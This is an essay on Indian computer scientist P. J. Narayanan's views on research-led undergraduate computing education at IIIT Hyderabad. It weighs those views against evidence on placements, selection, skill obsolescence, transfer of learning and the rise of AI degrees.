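# P. J. Narayanan on teaching AI and computer science in India

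## Who Narayanan is and where he has stated his views

P. J. Narayanan (born 1963) is an Indian computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. He directed the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), a small research university in southern India, from April 2013 to August 2025, and remains a professor there. As director, he argued in interviews, articles and addresses that undergraduates should learn by doing research, and that a computing degree should prepare them for a whole career, not only for their first job. His views bear on what computing students should learn when AI systems can write much of the code.

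### Career

Narayanan earned his first degree, in computer science and engineering, from IIT Kharagpur, one of the government's Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), in 1984. He then spent two years as a development engineer at CMC, a computer company in Secunderabad, where he helped design hardware for an Indian-language word processor. In 1986 he left for the University of Maryland, where he completed his doctorate in 1992. The university's *Alumnus P.J. Narayanan Elected Director of IIIT at Hyderabad* (2013) names Larry Davis, a computer vision researcher, as his adviser.

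From 1992 to 1996 he worked at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. EducationWorld's *P.J. Narayanan*, a magazine interview, calls him a former professor of robotics there, which seems to be loose wording. Narayanan's own homepage lists the post as "Research Faculty Member", a category that American universities usually separate from tenured professors with a regular teaching load. The difference hardly affects his standing as a researcher but matters a little more for his standing as a teacher, because a professorship would suggest four years of American classroom experience that the homepage does not record. The first post he lists with "professor" in its title is the one he took in Hyderabad in 2000.

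Narayanan did his best-known early work in Pittsburgh. *Virtualized Reality* (Narayanan, Rander and Kanade, 1997) describes a system that films an event from many sides at once and reconstructs it in three dimensions, so that a viewer can watch it from inside a virtual environment. By 1997 he had returned to India to head the computer vision and virtual reality group at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bangalore, a laboratory of the government's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO).

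He joined IIIT Hyderabad as an associate professor in 2000, two years after it opened. He founded its Centre for Visual Information Technology and ran it until 2013, became a full professor in 2004, and was dean of research from 2006 until he took over as director. Much of his research in this period concerned graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. He worked out how to run graph algorithms, sorting and computer vision tasks on them, and in 2008 the chipmaker Nvidia made him a fellow of its programme for general computing on GPUs. GPUs later became the standard hardware for training large AI models. From 2012 to 2014 he was president of ACM India, the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists. By 2023 he sat on the society's global Technology Policy Council. Ashoka University's *Narayanan P J*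 also lists him as an adviser to the university's School of Advanced Computing.

He speaks from experience about both AI, which he worked in for decades before it was fashionable, and research training, which he organised first as dean and then as director. His homepage does not list education among his research interests. When he defends research training in interviews, he appeals to experience and employers' opinions rather than to studies that compare students taught in different ways.

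### The institute

IIIT Hyderabad is separate from IIT Hyderabad, a government institute that opened near the same city ten years later. It is also not one of the 25 Indian Institutes of Information Technology that share its initials, although Narayanan says its model guided the creation of 20 of them.

In Careers360's *IT education goes beyond computers, says former IIIT Bangalore director*, the former director recalls that N. Seshagiri, who created the government's National Informatics Centre, wrote to several IIT directors to propose a separate institute for information technology inside the IITs, and that they did not think it was a good idea. When the central government announced such an institute as part of its technology policy in 1998, three southern states competed for it. Chandrababu Naidu, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, quickly took up the idea and started an institute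 in Hyderabad.

The institute runs as a non-profit public-private partnership. Narayanan explained how this works in *IIIT-Hyderabad has the largest group in AI and machine learning in India*, an interview with Chakraborty for the technology magazine DataQuest. The partnership covers all operations, and all building beyond the original land and first buildings. A large part of the research money still comes from the state, through ministries and bodies such as DRDO, but the institute has to compete for it, and each grant has its own goals and deliverables. Companies also pay for some research, and the institute adds part of its income from tuition fees and executive courses. He told EducationWorld that neither government nor the private sector guarantees any funding for its running costs or buildings.

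That separates IIIT Hyderabad from the IITs, which are government institutions with public budgets. Narayanan told Chakraborty that most Indian institutions outside the government system concentrate on teaching and lack the research atmosphere of leading universities, whereas IIIT Hyderabad set out from the start to do research without being part of government. His models were Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Princeton. In BW Education's *IIIT Hyderabad's Director Discusses Contributions To Technology & Research*, he called the institute "neither private nor government" and said it tries to combine the social purpose of government institutions with the dynamism of private ones.

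It is small. Narayanan put the student body at 2,000 when he spoke to EducationWorld, against roughly 4,500 at IIT Hyderabad, and there are about 130 teachers, or one for every 15 students. He hoped to "double" the number of students to 5,000 by 2047. (Twice 2,000 is 4,000, so his figures are best taken as round ones.) About 500 people graduate each year. Mittal (2025), in *IIIT Hyderabad Convocation*, breaks down the class of July 2025, which numbered 529:

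| Degree | Graduates |
| --- | --- |
| Bachelor of Technology (BTech) | 109 |
| BTech with honours | 64 |
| Dual degree (a bachelor's with a master's by research) | 101 |
| Master of Technology | 141 |
| Master of Science by research | 49 |
| Master of Science in Information Technology | 48 |
| Doctorate | 17 |

Just over half of the class, 274 people, took a bachelor's degree or a dual degree. A little under a third, 167 people, took a research degree, which could be the dual degree, the master's by research or the doctorate.

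The institute has done AI research from the beginning. Its first research centre worked on natural language processing, mainly translation. Centres for computer vision, robotics, speech and cognitive science followed. In 2015 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, endowed the Kohli Centre on Intelligent Systems to bring this work together. Narayanan told Chakraborty that the early groups started when AI "was not hot by any standard", and that the investment paid off a decade later. He has called the result the largest AI group in India and said it ranks first in the country and about hundredth in the world for AI research, without specifying whose ranking he meant.

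Research training was the institute's policy before Narayanan arrived. He told EducationWorld that it had been the philosophy of the curriculum "from the start", which means 1998, and Rajeev Sangal was director before him. The policy Narayanan defends is therefore one he inherited, ran for twelve years and evidently believes in.

### The public record

IIIT Hyderabad's blog carries six posts under Narayanan's name, including a piece on technology in film and a tribute to F. C. Kohli, the pioneer of the Indian software industry after whom the AI centre is named. Only one post, *Why Parents Need to be Equal Partners in Education*, is mainly about education. It briefly explains the welcome sessions the institute holds for new students and their families. In it, Narayanan asks parents to look beyond starting salaries and to help their children think about what they want to do with their skills.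 The post is undated but probably dates from 2019 or 2020, since it announces the recording of the 2019 session for parents and the blog lists it below the tribute to Kohli, who died in November 2020.

*Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2023, is Narayanan's longest piece of writing on AI. The newspaper The Hindu had just published an abridged version as an opinion article. He wrote it seven months after the release of ChatGPT to assess the dangers of AI and call for regulation in India. He marked the views as "strictly personal", which distinguishes them from his statements as director. He mentions education once, in an apparently ironic remark that no student needs to learn to write now that a machine can do it.

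Narayanan says more about teaching in the interviews, though briefly, since most of the questions concern research projects, industry and rankings. The BW Education interview is probably from 2023, because he says in it that the institute has existed for 25 years. He also mentions that the institute decided against separate bachelor's and master's degrees in AI. Chakraborty's interview took place between 2022 and August 2025, because Narayanan was still director and describes the results of a road-safety project that began in 2022. In it, he argues most fully that research teaches students to find solutions for themselves and that a degree should serve them for forty years, two arguments he repeats elsewhere.

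A second DataQuest interview, easily confused with the first, appeared in the printed magazine in March 2025. Pratima H (2025), in *Good teaching is necessary for good research and vice-versa*, began by asking about misconduct in Indian research. Narayanan replied in part that regulators require a doctorate of every college teacher, including those in the teaching institutions that make up most of Indian higher education. He said that understanding and the ability to teach should be enough at those institutions, and that the rule tempts some people into short cuts. His answer shows that, although he wants research in every course at his own institute, he did not expect every college lecturer to be a researcher.

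The EducationWorld interview is from about 2025, as he says in it that the institute is 27 years old. BW Businessworld's *Research-Led Curriculum for All Our Programmes* followed on 14 June 2025. Its headline, in quotation marks, restates his usual position, and the interview opens with the institute's AI research.

Narayanan also spoke to the technology site TechGig about how universities can shape the Indian IT industry. IIIT Hyderabad announced the interview among items from around October 2024, but its notice includes only the introduction, without his answers. In that introduction, TechGig mentions a large skill gap, with companies always looking for technically strong candidates, but this is not evidence of what Narayanan thinks about the gap.

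Narayanan's claims about his own institute call for caution. He had more reason than most directors to promote it, because a university without guaranteed funding depends on its reputation with students, companies and grant-makers, and the interviews were a chance to build that reputation. Some of what he said in them is plainly salesmanship. He told Chakraborty that in 2006 or 2007 "a big company" had judged that IIIT Hyderabad produced more high-quality computer science graduates than all the IITs combined. He named neither the company nor its measure, so nobody can check the claim. He also told BW Education that no other institution in the world offers dual degrees like the institute's, but gave no sign that he had checked.

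Claims of this sort are weak evidence about whether research training works. The interviews are much better evidence of what he believed, because he gave several publications the same account of research training over some years. He could still have been repeating a practised institutional line, so the remarks that did the institute no obvious good deserve extra weight. In his conversation with Pratima H, for example, he complained about compulsory doctorates and criticised the incessant ranking of universities, which he thought drove weaker ones to bogus publications. He was not consistent about rankings, since at about the same time he was quoting the institute's rank to EducationWorld and setting a place in the world's top 25 as its goal for 2047.

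### The change of director and after

Narayanan announced at the institute's graduation ceremony on 15 July 2025 that he was stepping down. Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow of the government think tank NITI Aayog and a former president of the software industry association Nasscom, gave the main address. INDToday's *IIIT Hyderabad* reports at length her advice to graduates to embrace failure, guard their integrity and build human connections. Neither that report nor Mittal's quotes Narayanan on education.

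A month later he gave the institute's Independence Day address, which he published on the blog as *Independence in the Age of Algorithms*. It is about India's dependence on foreign software and cloud services. He proposed that Indian institutions build and maintain their own versions of open-source systems, and estimated that 50 professionals could produce a verified operating system in a few months. He did not discuss the curriculum, though he asked students to join the work.

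Sandeep Shukla, a cybersecurity researcher from IIT Kanpur, took over as director the same month. In INDToday's *Prof Sandeep Shukla Takes Charge As New Director Of IIIT Hyderabad*, Narayanan said that student admissions, graduations and faculty numbers had all doubled in his twelve years as director, and that research output had risen substantially. Shukla's stated plans included a cybersecurity research centre and remote courses in technical skills for people without access to ordinary college education. Shukla is also responsible for what the institute has done since, such as opening a centre for educational technology in 2026.

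Narayanan joined an AI roundtable with Prime Minister Narendra Modi in early 2026, according to a headline in IIIT Hyderabad's news list. There were two such meetings that January. The Prime Minister's website, PMIndia, describes the first, on 8 January, as a discussion with 12 Indian AI start-ups. The second brought together chief executives and academics, and *PM Modi holds AI roundtable with industry leaders* (Sarkar, 2026) mentions unnamed experts from IIIT Hyderabad among them. A professor seems more likely to have attended the second, but the headline's reference to ethical AI fits the first just as well. None of these accounts includes any remarks by Narayanan.

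Around the middle of 2026 he also took part in TechForward 2026, an evening on AI and university-industry cooperation that the institute held with a local software association. IIIT Hyderabad's notice lists him and Shukla in the line-up but quotes neither. The interviews and posts from his directorship therefore give his views on education only up to August 2025, and he may have revised them since.

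## Research as training for undergraduates

Narayanan uses "research-led education" to mean a curriculum in which every programme and course has a research component and undergraduates can join the institute's research groups long before they graduate. He told EducationWorld that this "makes every student a researcher" and prepares them for product development and other professional work as well as for research. All students do some research in their coursework, but only some spend two or more years in a laboratory.

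Undergraduate research differs from final projects, industry internships and research degrees. Most engineering degrees end with a project, which at IIIT Hyderabad lasts a year. A student can complete it by building a working system, without finding out anything new. Industry internships take up a summer and introduce students to the world of work, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *Undergraduate Curriculum*. The master's by research normally takes two years and ends with the defence of a thesis, according to the institute's *Academic programmes*. An undergraduate in a research group still takes ordinary courses and need not write a thesis unless they have chosen the dual degree.

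### How the curriculum works

Rajeev Sangal gives the fullest account of the design in *A Research Oriented Undergraduate Curriculum*, which he wrote in 2011 while he was director. He names three goals: the ability to analyse, the ability to build, and "caring and character". He also wants students to cope with unstructured situations and to learn how to learn, two themes that Narayanan later took up in his interviews.

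The main obstacle was the timetable, because compulsory courses usually fill the early years of a computing degree. A second-year student who wants to work on machine translation also needs courses in AI and linguistics. Sangal's first step was to teach practical skills early. Computer science students took a workshop course in each of their first three semesters, covering scripting, Unix utilities, network programming, databases and graphical interfaces. In the third semester every student did a project, usually a complete application, with help from the whole faculty. Students therefore used databases before studying them properly, and ran into the problems the theory would later explain. Sangal calls this pattern "practice-theory-practice". The early training also reassured students who wanted to postpone a standard course to do research, since they would not lack skills their classmates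 had.

He also kept the list of compulsory courses short and loosened their order. Students had to take databases, networks, compilers and AI, but could choose when. Someone interested in language processing could take AI and linguistics early and leave databases and networks for later.

In 2008 the institute wanted computer science and electronics students to learn more of each other's subjects, but this would have added two or three compulsory courses and displaced the early electives. To make room, it let computer science students choose six advanced courses, three on foundations and three on systems, from a list of ten. Sangal credits the idea of this "bouquet core" to Narayanan, who was then dean of research and later became responsible for the curriculum.

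The bouquet let computer science students graduate without the full course on networks or the one on software engineering, so they gave up some coverage of their field in exchange for depth. Sangal expected them to learn the rest from classmates or by themselves, which requires the independence that the design is supposed to teach. His statement that research did not substantially reduce breadth is about science and the humanities, and the humanities did keep about a sixth of the credits.

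Students could try a course in a research area in their fourth semester and do a project in it the following summer. They chose an area formally at the start of the fifth semester, and from there the routes divided:

| Route | Length | Project work | Can the student leave it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BTech | Four years | One project over the sixth and seventh semesters | Can switch to the dual degree by the sixth semester |
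| BTech with honours | Four years | Projects in one research area from the fifth to the eighth semester | Yes, and still receive the ordinary BTech |
| Dual degree | Five years | The honours projects, then a year on a thesis | Not if admitted to it from the start, under the 2015 rules |

The honours route required 176 credits and the ordinary BTech 168. The extra eight credits were all for project work and equalled two courses. Projects and workshops together made up only 14 percent of the honours degree, so even honours students spent most of their time on courses. The dual degree was more demanding. By 2015 IIIT Hyderabad required dual-degree students to earn 16 credits beyond the BTech, average more than 8 in their four honours projects, and write a thesis worth another 24 credits.

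Between 30 and 40 percent of BTech students chose honours, and few dropped out, though Sangal and his colleagues had expected 1 or 2 percent to want research. Honours also helped the laboratories, which gave the institute a good reason to involve undergraduates apart from training them. A Master of Technology student has only about a year for a thesis, so each class leaves just as the next one starts. Honours students stay for two years and dual-degree students for three, long enough for older students to hand work over to younger ones. By 2011 the language group had 130 members and the computer vision group 90.

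### Changes under Narayanan

The institute developed this design while Sangal was director and kept it under Narayanan. The largest revision came in March 2018, when the institute's senior academics approved a new undergraduate curriculum proposed by Jayanthi Sivaswamy, the dean of academics, as IIIT Hyderabad's *Academic Council Meeting* (2018) records. The first students to follow it graduated in 2022.

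The newer version, in IIIT Hyderabad's *CSE Curriculum*, requires 161 credits, about two-fifths of them in various electives. It keeps the bouquet, now with five courses, and the choice between an ordinary project and honours work. Some topics, such as automata theory, last only half a semester, and every second-year student takes a course on data and machine learning. The first fully open elective comes in the fifth semester. Sangal had wanted students to sample research areas in the fourth semester, but the newer plan's electives that semester are three short ones in theory and foundations. On paper, that leaves a little less room for an early start in research.

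Narayanan also changed admissions. From 2018 the institute admitted dual-degree students through a separate process, while most BTech applicants continued to compete on their marks in JEE Main, a national engineering entrance examination. Sangal had already noticed that some weaker applicants took the dual degree only to get into a prestigious institute, and then did badly. The blogger dsanghi, who had long recommended the institute to applicants, discussed the problem with the director and dean in February 2018. He reported in *Changes in IIIT Hyderabad Admission Process* (2018) that most dual-degree students had missed the BTech by a couple of marks and had no particular interest in research. Other students also looked down on them for their lower marks, although the dual-degree students published in good places and did much for the institute's reputation.

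### The argument

Narayanan set out most of his reasoning in his interview with Chakraborty. He added the part about careers in IIIT Hyderabad's *Covering Letter from the Director* (2018), which he wrote for applicants and their parents. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Research consists of exploration and of solving unstructured problems.
2. Students who do research learn to find solutions by themselves.
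3. Employers value people who can do this.
4. Research training therefore serves future engineers and entrepreneurs as well as future academics.

Research involves unstructured problems almost by definition, although an undergraduate who joins a group of 90 people may well get a well-defined piece of someone else's problem. Employers surely value people who can work without detailed instructions, but the claim that research produces this ability is doubtful. Narayanan also needs to show that research teaches it better than other uses of the same hours, such as building software for real users, and he does not make that comparison.

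Sangal writes that employers also praised non-honours students for handling unstructured problems well. He suggests that these students may have picked up "research aptitude" from their classmates. That is possible, but the early workshops and course projects, which every student took, could explain it equally well, as could the ability these students had when they arrived. If the workshops were the main cause, other colleges could copy the valuable part of the curriculum without building laboratories.

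### Participation and placements

Narayanan told EducationWorld that over 60 percent of undergraduates work on projects in the institute's research centres for two years. He did not explain how he counted them, but the graduation figures are consistent with his claim. In 2025, honours and dual-degree students made up 165 of the 274 people who graduated with a bachelor's or dual degree, or 60 percent. They made up 172 of 267, or 64 percent, in IIIT Hyderabad's figures for July 2026.

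This is a very high share, but much of it comes from the dual degree, which requires research. Among students on the four-year course, 37 percent took honours in 2025 and 43 percent in 2026, close to the 30 to 40 percent that Sangal reported in 2011. The numbers also cast doubt on the claim that every student becomes a researcher, since more than a third of undergraduates still leave with an ordinary BTech, and their research may be limited to courses and a final project.

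Undergraduates co-author fewer papers than this participation might suggest. In his 2018 letter, Narayanan wrote of "over a dozen" top-class publications a year with undergraduate co-authors. He may have been counting only the most selective venues, since IIIT Hyderabad's *IIITH celebrates 21st convocation* (2022) reports 655 papers in a year for the whole institute. Most undergraduate researchers probably do not publish at that level. This hardly weakens his case, because he values research for its effect on students, who can learn a good deal from a failed project.

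Narayanan cites hiring as evidence of how research training affects careers. He told EducationWorld that placements, the jobs students get through campus recruitment, were "proof" that industry saw them as problem solvers. He told Chakraborty that alumni work in disproportionate numbers in the core product groups of multinational companies and in research groups at companies such as Tata Consultancy Services. He also said that Facebook and Apple hired only from IIIT Hyderabad in their first year of campus recruitment in India. He gave no figures for the alumni and did not name the institutions he was comparing them with.

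The recruitment figures that the institute does publish are of little help because they do not separate honours students from the rest. In 2022, 145 companies registered, 76 recruited online and 57 made offers.

Placements also depend heavily on the market. Narayanan, the institute's first placement coordinator, recalls in IIIT Hyderabad's *25 Years Of IIITH* that 2002, when the first class graduated, was a very bad year. By 2012–13, he says, DataQuest ranked the institute first in the country for placements, ahead of all the IITs. Research had been at the centre of the curriculum throughout, but in the meantime the IT industry had recovered from a severe slump and employers had had ten years to get to know the institute. Good placements show that companies like the graduates, but not which part of their background the companies are paying for.

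### Selection

The most obvious rival explanation is selective admissions. IIIT Hyderabad chooses its students through competitive examinations and also recruits from the training camps for the international science and mathematics olympiads. It tells recruiters that many of its students turned down places at IITs. Such students would probably find good jobs after any decent computing degree, and companies that recruit on campus may hire them largely because they passed the entrance examination. Students who volunteer for honours are also likely to be more curious or more diligent than those who do not. Even if honours graduates had better careers, that alone would not show that research had caused the difference.

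Separating the effect of the course from that of the intake would require comparing students who were alike at the start but had different amounts of research training. The old admissions system came close to providing this comparison. Before 2018, many applicants just above the cut-off entered the BTech, while others a couple of marks below it took the dual degree, which required research. A difference of two marks in an entrance examination is almost no evidence of a difference in ability. If those just below the cut-off were doing better work ten years later, the course would be a more plausible cause than the intake.

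Even this comparison would have flaws. Some of the BTech students chose honours anyway, the dual-degree students had an extra year of study, and some applicants who missed the BTech must have gone elsewhere. It would still be much better evidence than a list of recruiters, and the institute ought to have most of the necessary records. The 2018 reform was probably good for the laboratories, but it ruled out the comparison for later classes, because students now apply to the dual degree partly out of interest in research.

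The pre-2018 students offer a small hint in Narayanan's favour. According to dsanghi, those with slightly lower marks were publishing in top venues, so students evidently did not need the higher marks to be productive in research. But these students also had a year set aside for research, and most employers do not hire people for their papers.

### Whether other colleges could copy it

Even if research training works as well as Narayanan believes, most Indian colleges would struggle to adopt it because they have few research groups for students to join. IIIT Hyderabad was built around such groups. In *Building a Research University* (2011), Sangal, the institute's former director, explains that it has research centres instead of departments. A college cannot get the same effect just by changing its timetable, because it also needs teachers who do research, money to support them, and enough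 students in each group to keep projects going from one year to the next.

The early workshops, the short list of compulsory courses and the open-ended projects would be easier for other colleges to adopt. They require committed teachers and the freedom to change the syllabus, but not research grants.

The institute has tried to take some research training to other colleges through its College Research Affiliate Program. By 2022 the program had reached 535 students and 25 teachers at six colleges, in speech processing and the networking of everyday devices. These students get much less research training than its own undergraduates. IIIT Hyderabad describes one-month internships, in areas chosen to suit the job market, that teach the basics of a research field and include a project. A month can interest a student in research, but it hardly leaves time to get stuck on a problem and find a way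 out, which is the experience Narayanan's argument depends on.

Training teachers may have a longer-lasting effect than training students, since teachers stay at a college after their students leave. In 2024 the institute's data hub planned a five-month programme for teachers from other colleges, along with a two-year minor in machine learning, according to Telangana Today's *iHub-Data at IIIT-Hyderabad announces collaborative initiative* (2024).

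Two of Narayanan's remarks to EducationWorld bear on the problem of scale, though he made both in answer to other questions. When the magazine asked about the institute's goals, he said its focus was "on impact, not numbers". A small institution can have a large impact if its graduates go on to lead companies and laboratories. That is a good reason to keep IIIT Hyderabad small, but it does not help students at colleges without research groups. The remark also fits his view that lecturers at teaching colleges should not need doctorates. He seems to have regarded research-led education as right for institutions like his own, but not as a plan for the whole country.

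Asked about India's growth, he also called the country's research spending "very inadequate" and its funding mechanisms confusing and full of elaborate procedures, and warned that India risked falling behind other nations. He had faced the difficulty of funding research himself, and told Chakraborty that paying for it out of an institution's own resources is "very tricky". The benefits go to society and take time to arrive, he said, which is why governments everywhere pay for academic research.

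More money and simpler rules would help places that already do research, but whether they would create research groups elsewhere depends on how the government distributes the money. Narayanan's institute competes for grants partly on its track record. A college without a track record would lose most of those competitions, so a larger budget distributed the same way would mainly expand existing groups. To spread research-led education, the government would have to set aside money for colleges just starting research and accept that some of their early work will be poor.

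## Fundamentals, tools and the purpose of a degree

Research training takes time that students could spend learning what employers want this year. Narayanan defends it on the grounds that a career lasts far longer than any employer's current requirements. He told Chakraborty that the institute trains students for "the last job they take up 40 years after graduation", rather than the first one they want. Nobody knows what that last job will involve, so he wanted a degree to develop abilities that would still be useful then: learning to learn (mastering new subjects without a teacher), curiosity and a problem-solving attitude. He added that once students focus on these, "the skills required for today become easy".

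The last remark matters because students lose little by putting general abilities first only if curious problem solvers really do pick up current skills easily. Otherwise, their first job will be worse, although their last will be better.

Everything on Narayanan's list is a habit or an ability, whereas his successor, Sandeep Shukla, lists subjects. In The Hans India's *The real outcome of education is adaptability, not just employability*, Shukla gives priority to computer systems, algorithms, networking, operating systems and cryptography, because tools and platforms will change. The two positions are close, but Shukla's needs evidence that some knowledge stays useful for decades, while Narayanan's needs evidence that people carry a way of working from one subject to another.

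### How quickly skills lose value

Job advertisements in the United States give good evidence that technical skills become outdated. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million online advertisements from 2007 and 2019. Many of the 2019 advertisements listed skills that had been rare or unknown in 2007. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), the share listing machine learning or AI rose from 3.9 to 20.4 percent.

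They then looked at what graduates earned at different ages. Early in their careers, people with degrees in computer science or engineering earned about 45 percent more than graduates in most other subjects. By age 50 the advantage was 33 percent. For business graduates it fell from about 38 to 20 percent, while graduates in the natural and social sciences gained ground as they aged. (An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, reported a much steeper fall for applied STEM degrees, of more than half in the first ten years.)

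Deming and Noray explain the pattern with a simple model. A worker's earnings in year *t* of a career are

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here *w* is the pay the career offers, *H* is what the worker learned in college, *a* is what they learn each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The middle term grows with experience, and the last term shrinks. It shrinks fastest in careers whose tasks change quickly, so people in those careers gain less from experience.

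This supports Narayanan's view that current skills lose value, but it fits his conclusion less well. Computer science graduates still earn a third more at 50, so a student who cared only about pay would choose the fast-changing subject anyway. The figures also compare people of different ages in the same years, not the same people as they grew older. Because they treat computer science as one subject, they cannot show whether a computing degree with more theory or research holds its value better than one with more tools.

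### A framework or linear algebra

An invented example shows what the choice might mean for one student. Suppose someone graduating in 2026 has room for one more course. One option teaches a current machine-learning framework, a software library for building and training models. The other teaches probability and linear algebra. Say that the framework is worth 100 points in the first job, because the graduate can use it from the first week, and the mathematics 60. Now apply the last term of Deming and Noray's formula to the two courses, with made-up rates of loss:

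| Course | Loss per year | First job, 2026 | 20 years later, 2046 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework that dates quickly | 15% | 100 | 4 |
| Framework that lasts | 5% | 100 | 36 |
| Probability and linear algebra | 2% | 60 | 40 |

The mathematics overtakes the short-lived framework in the fourth year. It takes more than 16 years to overtake the durable one, and the two are still nearly level after 20. The result therefore depends heavily on how long the tool lasts, and some tools last a long time. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, dates from 2006 and is still part of the first-year programming course in IIT Hyderabad's *Course Details*. The reading list for the same course includes a book from 2000 on Prolog, a programming language once popular in AI and now little used.

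The table leaves out what each graduate can learn later, and counting it would probably favour Narayanan's view. Spandana Raj Babbula, an engineer at Google, says in Shaastra's *The AI Engine* (2025) that to move into work on large language models, she had to learn the framework JAX and how to program specialised AI chips on the job. Few employers would give an engineer a semester to study linear algebra. Babbula now sits on hiring panels and finds that most technology companies want new graduates with strong mathematical foundations, so the mathematics may be worth more than 60 at the start. But they also want people who can already program those chips.

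Most students can take both courses. In the 2026 version of IIT Hyderabad's *B.Tech Curriculum* for AI, first-year students take three credits each of matrix theory and probability, and two of programming for AI. In the programming course, students learn the usual libraries and also write the code to train a neural network from scratch, which shows them what the libraries do.

### Whether learning to learn carries over

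A general education seems to help people stay employed as they age. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, used a survey from the 1990s to compare men with a general education to men with a vocational one in 11 countries. They measured how the employment gap between the two groups changed with age, which removes the effect of fixed differences between the people who choose each kind. Men with a vocational education were more likely to have work when young, but their advantage faded and later reversed. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, which rely heavily on apprenticeships.

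Austrian records of plant closures showed a similar pattern. Among workers who had lost their jobs, blue-collar workers, who had more vocational training, did better than white-collar workers at younger ages and worse after 50. This makes it less likely that the older men had chosen to retire early.

Hanushek and colleagues also found that in the apprenticeship countries, the gap in career-related training between the two groups shifted with age in favour of men with general education. Narayanan could take this as a sign that these men had learned how to learn. It could equally mean that employers offer more courses to people in office jobs.

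But the comparison is too broad to settle his case. Hanushek and colleagues count every university degree as general education, so IIIT Hyderabad's research-heavy degrees would fall in the same group as a degree built around current software. Deming and Noray instead describe four-year degrees in applied subjects, such as computing, as "high-skilled vocational education".

Psychologists have more direct evidence on whether people carry problem-solving skill between subjects, and it is mostly discouraging. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The students then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. They could solve this the way the general did, by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different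 directions. Most students did not see the connection until the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

If people miss a parallel with a story they saw minutes earlier, a degree can hardly guarantee that they will spot one decades later. The result does not rule out learning to learn, since two years in a laboratory give a student much more practice than one story does. A student who works on computer vision learns to read papers, design experiments and find out why a program fails. Those habits should carry over well to speech recognition, which uses similar methods, and less reliably to running a company. Linear algebra carries over more easily, because vision, speech and robotics all use it directly. That makes Shukla's list of subjects more reliable preparation than Narayanan's list of habits, although the best preparation surely includes both.

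Scientific knowledge can also become outdated. Shaastra's account of the new AI degrees mentions that employers have less use for older techniques of extracting features from images, because deep learning has largely replaced them. These techniques were once central to Narayanan's field.

The institute itself teaches people who have already graduated. Narayanan told Chakraborty that since 2005 it has let IT professionals in Hyderabad take one or two courses without elaborate admissions, and that 3,000 to 4,000 had done so. It also runs executive courses on AI and blockchains. Many of them may have studied elsewhere, but experienced engineers evidently still find teachers useful.

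### The first job

Students who need an income soon cannot plan mainly for their last job. Narayanan's advice carries little risk at a selective institute whose graduates are in demand, but even there some students come from families with little money. In *IIIT Hyderabad reputation on par with many IITs* (Tiwari, 2025), Shukla describes a separate admissions channel for these students and an alumni fund that encourages recipients to contribute once they are working.

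The risk is greater at weaker colleges. Shukla told Tiwari that many Indian engineers are unemployed or underemployed. For a graduate who might otherwise get no technical job, a course in a current tool could be worth much more than its 100 points, because it could lead to a job where they would learn more, and a graduate without a job gains no *a* in Deming and Noray's formula.

Shukla puts more explicit emphasis on current skills than Narayanan did. He told The Hans India that students may need to retrain several times, but "must first graduate with skills that are relevant today". Narayanan would presumably answer that these skills come easily. The institute's curriculum did not rely entirely on that, since it included early workshops on practical skills.

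### Degrees in AI

IIT Hyderabad began India's first BTech in AI in 2019, with about 20 places, according to Careers360's *IIT Hyderabad launches B.Tech. in Artificial Intelligence*. Its dean of research and development justified the degree by saying that demand for people with this training far exceeded supply, NDTV's *IIT Hyderabad Introduces India's First B.Tech in Artificial Intelligence Programme* reports. By August 2025 about ten IITs offered one, and competition for places had grown. The lowest entrance-exam rank that secured a place in AI at an IIT was 414 in 2024 and 298 in 2025, according to Shaastra.

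Narayanan told BW Education that IIIT Hyderabad had "deliberately decided not to have" bachelor's and master's degrees in AI, although every student could specialise in the subject and close to half of the institute's research theses were about AI or its uses. Around 2023 it also launched an online master's in computer science with a specialisation in AI. Narayanan did not say why the institute had decided against AI degrees. The 40-year argument would be a reason, but he did not connect it to the decision.

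Carnegie Mellon has offered a bachelor's degree in AI since 2018. Its dean of computer science, Martial Hebert, told Shaastra that a separate degree lets the university decide what students need to learn. Students who specialise through electives may just pick what interests them. This is a fair criticism of IIIT Hyderabad's flexible approach, though supervisors in its research groups can presumably steer students towards the courses they need.

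IIT Hyderabad's degree also teaches much more than current tools. Algorithms, data structures, probability and optimisation are all compulsory. But the degree has reduced its computer systems requirements. Students who entered in 2022 and 2023 had to take computer architecture, operating systems, compilers and two courses on databases, worth nine credits together. For those who entered from 2024, only a one-credit database course remains compulsory. The same revision moved matrix theory from the second year to the first.

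The degree has therefore replaced some fundamentals with others. Its graduates should understand the mathematics inside a model but may never have studied operating systems. By Shukla's list, that would be a serious gap. It would also matter for the project Narayanan proposed to students in 2025, which was to build an operating system.

### The how, the why and the what

In his post for parents, Narayanan divides education into three questions. The "how" is the skills of a subject, the "why" is the science behind them, and the "what" is what students should do with both for themselves, their families and society. He thinks institutions spend too much time on the "how" and only sometimes get to the "why". In the example above, the framework course is mainly about the "how" and the mathematics about the "why". Neither helps with the "what". The 40-year argument doesn't either, because a curious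 and adaptable graduate could spend 40 years on work that benefits nobody.

He says the institute aims to turn students into "Competent, Creative, and Caring individuals". These qualities fit the three questions only loosely, and he does not match them himself. Competence needs both the how and the why, creativity helps with all three, and caring bears mostly on the what. To answer the what, he asks students to think about what they value most, apart from what the media, friends, parents or society tell them. Shukla told Tiwari that the institute also teaches two courses on human values in small discussion groups, one of them in the first year.

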